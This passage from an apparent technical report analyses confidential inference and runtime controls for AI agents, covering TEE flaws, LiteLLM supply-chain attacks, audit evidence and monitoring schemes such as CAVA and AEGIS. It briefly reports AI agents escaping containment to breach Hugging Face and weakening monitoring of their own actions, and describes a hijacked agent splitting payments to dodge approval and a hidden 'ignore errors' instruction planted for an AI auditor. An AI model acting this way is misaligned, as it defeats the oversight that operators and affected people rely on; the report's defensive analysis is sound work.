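*K* is the TEE's public key, *m* is the prompt and *r* is the reply key. Venice could still replace the whole message with one containing its own reply key, but it could not include the customer's prompt because it cannot read *m*.

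The code was public, but four volunteer reviews since March had missed the problem. Miller did one of them, and Juraj Bednar, who had built software for encrypting requests to Venice, did two. KTibow showed that interception is possible but did not show that anyone at Venice has read a customer's answers. The Venice case is therefore weaker evidence of harm than Phala or NEAR AI, though the flaw defeats the service's main promise.

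### LiteLLM's two malicious releases

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets a program call more than 100 model services in the same format. Companies often run it as a gateway that stores their keys for those services, so one compromised gateway can expose every account it holds keys for. Attackers got malicious versions of LiteLLM onto PyPI twice in 2026.

In March, attackers used a stolen upload token to publish malicious releases of LiteLLM, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers. LiteLLM then announced a new release process that uses a separate repository. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the earlier malicious releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

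The second attack, on 21 October, went through the project's own release pipeline. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. The company noticed and deleted the file but never revoked the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). In October, an attacker used the key to get into an internal tool and steal access tokens for the project's GitHub account.

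The malicious version of LiteLLM stole credentials. It used Python's start-up hooks, which run code whenever Python starts, according to *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, a Microsoft analysis by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026). Users downloaded the package about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

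| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker published | With a stolen upload token | Through the official release pipeline |
| Would a signature from the site or pipeline look valid? | Yes, if the site signs every upload | Yes |
| Would required provenance expose it? | Yes, if earlier releases had statements from the real workflow | No |

Provenance checks could therefore have helped in March. In October, however, the official pipeline signed and shipped the malicious package, as in the SolarWinds attack, so a user who verified everything would still have installed it.

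Requiring a second person's approval did not help either, because the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them, as Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*. Revoking the master key in May would have blocked this route. The package was on PyPI for only an hour and 44 minutes, so a company that waited a day before installing new versions would also have avoided it, but would get urgent security fixes a day late.

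Remote attestation would have given an attentive customer another chance to catch the malicious version. A gateway that loaded it inside a TEE should have produced a new measurement, which a customer with a fixed list of reference values would have rejected. But if the operator had routinely approved every official release, the customer's software would have accepted this one too.

### Boundaries and logs

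From the inference server, the NEAR AI attacker reached an internal system behind a discontinued chat product and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system without a TEE. Under network rules like those in NVIDIA's deployment template, the same break-in would have exposed the requests on the inference server but should not have led to the account data. Limits on outgoing connections could also have made it harder for the malware in LiteLLM to send out stolen credentials.

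In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got past the boundary around them and breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has since rebuilt its containment. The security company HiddenLayer has analysed files that the intruding agent left in public repositories.

Logs made several of these incidents worse. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* reports that LiteLLM believes the attacker found its developers' GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal system that was open to the internet. NEAR AI had to revoke two customers' access keys because they were in its logs. The marketplace sellers stole prompts just by turning on logging. MiniMax's security logs stored links from requests marked for zero retention.

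A hash chain or Merkle tree would not have prevented any of this, because they protect a log from alteration but don't stop anyone from reading it. A provider can reduce the danger by logging a hash of each request instead of the request. If requests are short or predictable, it has to add a random number to each before hashing, or a thief could hash likely requests until one matched. The customer would keep the original request and the random number, and could later use them to prove what it had sent.

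### Which cases become public

These cases are few, and each is known because someone caught it. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from them, because a TEE that stopped an administrator from reading invoices would produce no incident report. Outsiders can also find faults more easily when a provider publishes its code and configuration. The weakness at Venice came to light because a researcher could study the design, which is much harder with an ordinary provider that publishes only a privacy policy.

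Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list other breaches from about the same time, one at the inference provider Fireworks that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber, and another at Lightning AI. The list shows that the cases above are not isolated, but not which controls failed.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies involved. NEAR AI, Phala and LiteLLM have published unflattering details, which makes their accounts more believable, but each decides what to investigate and when to stop. Dragos has a commercial interest too, since it sells security products and its findings support more testing. OpenRouter removed three providers after its own investigation, which gives the main finding some independent support.

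Researchers have little financial incentive to look for further faults. Miller knows of no private inference provider whose bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, covers this software.

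## Which controls runtime governance depends on

Runtime governance of the invoice agent consists of five tasks. The provider has to know which model and policy are running, make every payment pass the policy check, keep evidence for later review, and be able to stop the agent or revoke its access. It may also have to convince an outsider who distrusts it, such as the customer or a regulator. Removing one control can make one of these tasks fail while barely affecting another.

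### What fails without each control

The table below shows the effect of removing one control at a time, based on this report's own reasoning rather than a published result. In the first four rows, the provider is honest and the threats are intruders, careless staff and a hijacked agent. In the last row, the provider itself may cheat. A control is "essential" if none of the other four can do its job.

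| Task | No signing | No remote attestation | No runtime integrity | No logging | No boundary controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know which model and policy are running | A substitute could pass as the developer's model. A hash obtained directly from the developer would also work. | Little changes on the provider's own machines. On rented ones, it must trust the host. | Later changes go unnoticed. Daily restarts from a checked image limit how long they last. | Essential for knowing which version ran last month. | More people can change the files, but integrity checks can find many changes. |
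| Make every action pass the check | Someone could swap the policy file. Limiting who can edit it would also work. | Little changes. | An intruder could alter the gateway. Putting it on a separate machine makes this harder. | The check still works. | Essential. The agent can pay without going through the check. |
| Keep evidence | Nobody can prove who approved a payment. The bank's records help. | An honest provider's deployment records can show which model acted. | An altered program can write false entries. Other parties' records can expose them. | Essential. | Some actions may never reach the log. Comparing it with bank statements finds them later. |
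| Stop or revoke | Little changes if stop orders travel over an authenticated connection. | A key broker cannot refuse a bad version. Revoking the payment credential still works. | The provider notices trouble later. | The stop works, but the provider may not know what to undo. | Essential. The agent keeps its access. |
| Convince a distrustful outsider | The outsider cannot link the running files to the developer's release. A hash from the developer would also work. | Essential if the data must stay private. Otherwise, rerunning sampled answers can partly replace it. | The evidence covers only the start. | Essential for past events, and the log needs outside witnesses. | The outsider can rarely see these limits, but can set its own at its bank. |

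Boundary controls are essential to the two tasks that involve preventing something. An agent with the payment password in its memory can skip the gateway, even if every file is signed and the machine passes attestation. Remote attestation matters most for the task in the last row. A provider that only wants to control its own agent on its own machines would lose little by omitting it.

AI agents have sometimes weakened the monitoring of their own actions, so the policy, log and stop mechanism need to be where the agent cannot change them.

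OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer, follow rules the user sets and go through a separate check before they act. The check protects the user only if the agent cannot bypass it to reach its connected apps.

Anthropic has suggested a stricter arrangement for its models, in which a server would need a safety classifier's signature to run the model on a request. A small trusted program would enforce this, so someone who altered the rest of the server could not skip the classifier. Anthropic is also exploring key servers run by outside parties, who could refuse to give keys to new machines.

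### One payment under three schemes

Suppose the agent tries to pay supplier A 4,000 euros for invoice 17, and a manager has to approve the payment. The provider needs to know exactly what the manager approved. The agent might pay with a typed command, through a software library or by filling in a form on a website, and each method leaves a different record. A rule that matches the text of one command would miss the same payment made another way.

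Zexun Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, proposes converting all these records into one standard description and hashing it:

*F*(*a*) = H(canon(*C*(*a*)))

Here *a* is the raw action, *C*(*a*) is its standard description, canon writes selected fields in a fixed order, and H is a hash function. For the payment, the fields could include the payment tool, the operation, the account affected and whether the action is reversible. The manager's approval applies to the fingerprint *F*(*a*), not to the wording on the screen. If the agent then tries to pay a different account, the fingerprint changes and the approval no longer applies. A gate built on CAVA also ties each approval to one policy version, one session and a time limit.

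The fields included in the hash determine what the approval covers. CAVA's reference list has no field for the amount, so unless the provider adds one, payments of 4,000 and 40,000 euros to the same account could have the same fingerprint. The list does include the type of software the agent acted through, but the hash has to leave that field out so that the same payment has the same fingerprint in a browser and on a command line.

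Wang tested CAVA on 96 scenarios, each in four forms, or 384 in total. CAVA recognised the same action across its rewritten forms. A rule that matched the raw text and one that looked only at the first word both failed, but they are weak competitors. The paper also promotes a paid product, OSuite, and the public test leaves out OSuite's full software for interpreting actions.

CAVA identifies the payment but does not show that the customer owes the money. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, addresses this by copying how institutions control powerful people. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid licence, a patient record and a check for drug interactions, each confirmed by a separate source, but nobody has to monitor the doctor's reasoning. Salfeld-Nebgen calls such confirmations attestations, though they are signed statements of fact and have nothing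 to do with a machine's measurements. Applied to the invoice, the scheme would work like this:

1. The agent declares that it wants to pay supplier A. A central program, the hub, issues a random identifier for this request and lists the statements it needs.
2. The agent collects them. The purchasing system confirms an order for 4,000 euros, the warehouse confirms delivery and the manager approves. Each signs a statement that includes the identifier and an expiry time.
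3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and makes sure that no statement is missing. It then applies a fixed rule, for example that the payment must not exceed the order.
4. If everything passes, the hub makes the payment or gives the agent a narrow credential for it. Otherwise it refuses. It records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

The agent cannot reuse the manager's approval for invoice 18, because the identifier would not match. If the purchasing system has the agreed price, the scheme could also catch a real supplier who charges 3,900 euros for work worth 2,000. The simpler tool gateway described earlier would miss this overcharge.

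The hub could query the purchasing system and the warehouse directly, so it does not need signed statements to make its decision. The signatures let an auditor later verify the statements and reapply the rule without trusting the hub.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. A signature shows that the warehouse system confirmed the delivery, not that the goods arrived. A fact can change between the check and the payment, though a short expiry time reduces this risk. An agent can also split a harmful goal into steps that each pass the checks. For example, if only payments above 1,000 euros need the manager's approval, a hijacked agent could make five payments of 800 euros. Salfeld-Nebgen's proof of concept shows that the parts fit together, but not how well they resist attack or how much delay they add.

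*Attestation is All You Need* describes AEGIS, a system that monitors an agent's behaviour instead of approving individual actions. It is unrelated to the earlier gateway of the same name. AEGIS is designed for shared supercomputers, where a hijacked agent can use its owner's valid credentials to read files from several projects and send data out inside ordinary requests to a language model.

In AEGIS, each agent has a signed profile of the files, network destinations and tools its task requires, with limits on how much data it can send. A program on each machine watches the agent's requests to the operating system and regularly sends signed evidence to a central verifier. If the agent violates its profile, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its access to files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials. The verifier also compares agents and raises an alarm if one writes a file that another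 reads soon afterwards, because the two may be passing stolen data.

With evidence sent every second, AEGIS detected all four types of attack that its developers had implemented, with a median delay of under a second. It raised no false alarms on the harmless workflows they tested. The profiles alone detected 75% of the attacks. Detecting the rest required another layer that looks for known attack patterns, so it may miss new attacks.

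In the invoice example, AEGIS could detect the agent opening another customer's folder or contacting an unlisted server. It would probably miss a payment to the wrong account, because at the operating-system level the payment would appear only as an encrypted connection to a permitted service. Even a one-second delay is too long if the payment has already been sent. AEGIS could therefore supplement a payment gateway but not replace it. Its design also assumes that the operator controls the verifier and that the attacker has no administrator access, so its signed evidence would not convince someone who distrusts the operator.

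### Evidence, and what the law requires

How convincing a record is depends on who could have altered it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audit evidence on this basis.

| Grade | Evidence | What it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | Nothing |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | A Merkle log whose roots outsiders have witnessed | Later changes by the provider too |
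| 3 | Records made by attested software | False entries made before logging too |

Grade 3 assumes the hardware is sound. An audit is also graded on who controls the auditor and on whether the auditor's AI shares components with the AI under audit, and its overall grade is the lowest of the three.

Shared components matter if the provider uses a second model to check the invoice agent. If each model misses 20% of bad invoices and their mistakes are independent, both miss 4%. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. Adding more models of the same kind helps little. With *n* equally good reviewers and correlation *ρ*, the number of independent reviewers they are worth is

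*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation between model reviewers is 0.5, ten of them are equivalent to 1.8 independent reviewers, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. A fixed rule that compares bank accounts does not share the models' blind spots.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an ordinary internal audit would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. Such an audit uses an in-house team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs. The figure comes from a mathematical model with assumed inputs, including a 60% chance that the team reports what it finds, rather than from measurement.

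Good evidence can also cover less than it seems to. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a system that recorded hashes of web pages at 3,413 addresses. For each of 74 addresses, it had received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read, so it may have hashed only the start of the page. A TEE could still validly attest such a hash. An invoice log could likewise be authentic but cover only the first page of each invoice. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what was left out.

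The EU's AI Act will require AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work (Article 12). Providers and the organisations that use the systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26).

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably belongs to neither group.

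Article 12 does not require a hash chain or outside witnesses. A company could apparently comply with logs it can rewrite, which are only grade 1 evidence.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Readers can compare the dependency table with *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which rates twenty ways of governing AI models in use: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. These include the controls described here and others such as usage records and licensing.

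| Readiness | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial components in production | 15 | Usage records, output filters, rate limits, sandboxes, off-switches |
| About two to three years away | 2 | Attestation of inference in a TEE |
| About five to ten years away | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs, a hardware-backed certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy monitoring for each request |

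"In production" means that a major provider already uses the commercial components, not that a regulator could rely on the result. For example, Ansari counts signatures on tool calls and agents' reasoning as in production. Anthropic's signatures let its own service confirm that Claude wrote the reasoning a customer sends back, but outsiders can't use them to prove where that reasoning came from.

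Ansari also rates each mechanism against adversaries of three strengths in four roles: developer, deployer (whoever runs the model), user and fine-tuner. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a weak user. None is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, though TEE attestation, tool-call signatures and rate limits give partial protection. The other seventeen are inadequate. This is mainly because a state can run a model on its own machines, away from the company whose filters and limits would otherwise apply.

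This pattern broadly agrees with the dependency table. All seven enforcement mechanisms are adequate against a weak deployer, only TEE attestation and tool-call signatures are adequate against one of medium strength, and none is adequate against a strong one. Limits therefore work mainly when the operator is not a capable adversary, and cryptographic evidence becomes more important when it is.

Ansari assigned the ratings using academic papers and documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, saved on 22 May 2026. A second person rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. The second person did not rate the mechanisms against adversaries, so the finding about states depends on Ansari's judgement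 alone.

Some of those ratings are hard to defend. Ansari gives rate limits a partial rating on the assumption that a state would still need a commercial platform to operate at scale, but a state with enough machines of its own would not. Ansari also sets out to rate the per-answer certificates as if companies had already built them, but then rates them inadequate against a state because no company has built them. The overall finding is more convincing than these individual ratings, because a state that owns the servers can also attack the hardware.

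The paper also states that Anthropic and OpenAI "do not document confidential inference". Taken literally, this is wrong about Anthropic, which published its white paper with Pattern Labs in June 2025. But Anthropic presented the work as early research that might or might not lead to a product, and *OpenPcc* criticises the white paper for offering no deployable implementation.

According to Faisal, OpenAI introduced its privacy framework on 29 September 2026, 19 days after the date on Ansari's paper. Miller mentions an earlier OpenAI white paper but gives no date for it, so it may already have existed when Ansari saved the documentation. Ansari's statement is therefore defensible only if it refers to product documentation in May 2026.

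It is now out of date in any case, since OpenAI is testing private inference with customers. Ansari's estimate of two to three years for TEE attestation also looks cautious. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service that lets customers check a machine's evidence before sending it data, but Cohere is not among the four companies Ansari examined.

### Monitoring without reading the data

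A regulator may want to know whether a provider applies an agreed misuse filter to every request. Normally it would have to read customers' prompts or trust the provider. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the filter and the model can run together in measured software. The regulator could then check the attestation evidence and receive only a count of alerts, without seeing the prompts.

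*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supports using trusted execution environments (TEEs) to monitor AI while preserving privacy. It argues that zero-knowledge proofs are far slower than TEEs, and that confidential virtual machines, unlike early TEEs, can run ordinary programs. Google, Microsoft and Tencent already offer confidential virtual machines in their clouds.

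The designer of such a system has to decide who receives the alerts. Sending them straight to the customer, as in the Anthropic scheme that 凤凰网 describes, helps a company whose employee or agent is misusing the model. But alerts that go only to the customer would not stop misuse by the customer. OpenAI's scheme avoids part of this problem because OpenAI also learns the type of alert. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. For example, a customer contesting a false alarm might have to reveal the private text that caused it.

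A regulator may also need to check things that a filter cannot show, such as whether the provider's payment gateway refuses unlisted accounts. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts an AI auditor inside a TEE, where it can read a company's private code. An inspector asks the auditor questions and receives only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer conveys at most two bits, so a 40-question session can reveal at most 80 bits. That is too little to extract a 256-bit key, although four such sessions could in theory be enough.

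Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The auditor checked five properties of each and could tell the right code from wrong code used as a control. The auditor can run a small model entirely inside the TEE, but harder questions may need a more capable outside model, whose provider would then see some of the code.

A dishonest company could also hide an instruction such as "ignore errors" in a file that the auditor reads. Rowstron does not claim to prevent this. The system keeps a hash chain of everything the auditor read. Someone could later use this chain to prove what the company did, but only if they obtain and examine the files. The chain does not show that the company's service runs the code the company presented, so the inspector would still need attestation of the live machine.

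One objection to relying on TEEs is that attested code can still behave badly. The approved filter might miss a cleverly worded request, or an intruder might take it over after it started, as happened to the approved software at NEAR AI. The regulator would have to test the filter separately, and again after each update.

The other objection is that the provider owns the hardware. When a regulator monitors a provider in the provider's own building, the provider has both a motive to cheat and the physical access that attacks like TEE.fail require. Surprise inspections and sealed servers might be enough to guard against an ordinary company, but probably not against a state.

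A provider could also pass every check on its attested machines and run a second, unmonitored service elsewhere. Attestation shows what a particular machine is running, but not how many machines the provider uses. To find unattested machines, a regulator would need something outside the five controls, such as a register of who owns the chips.
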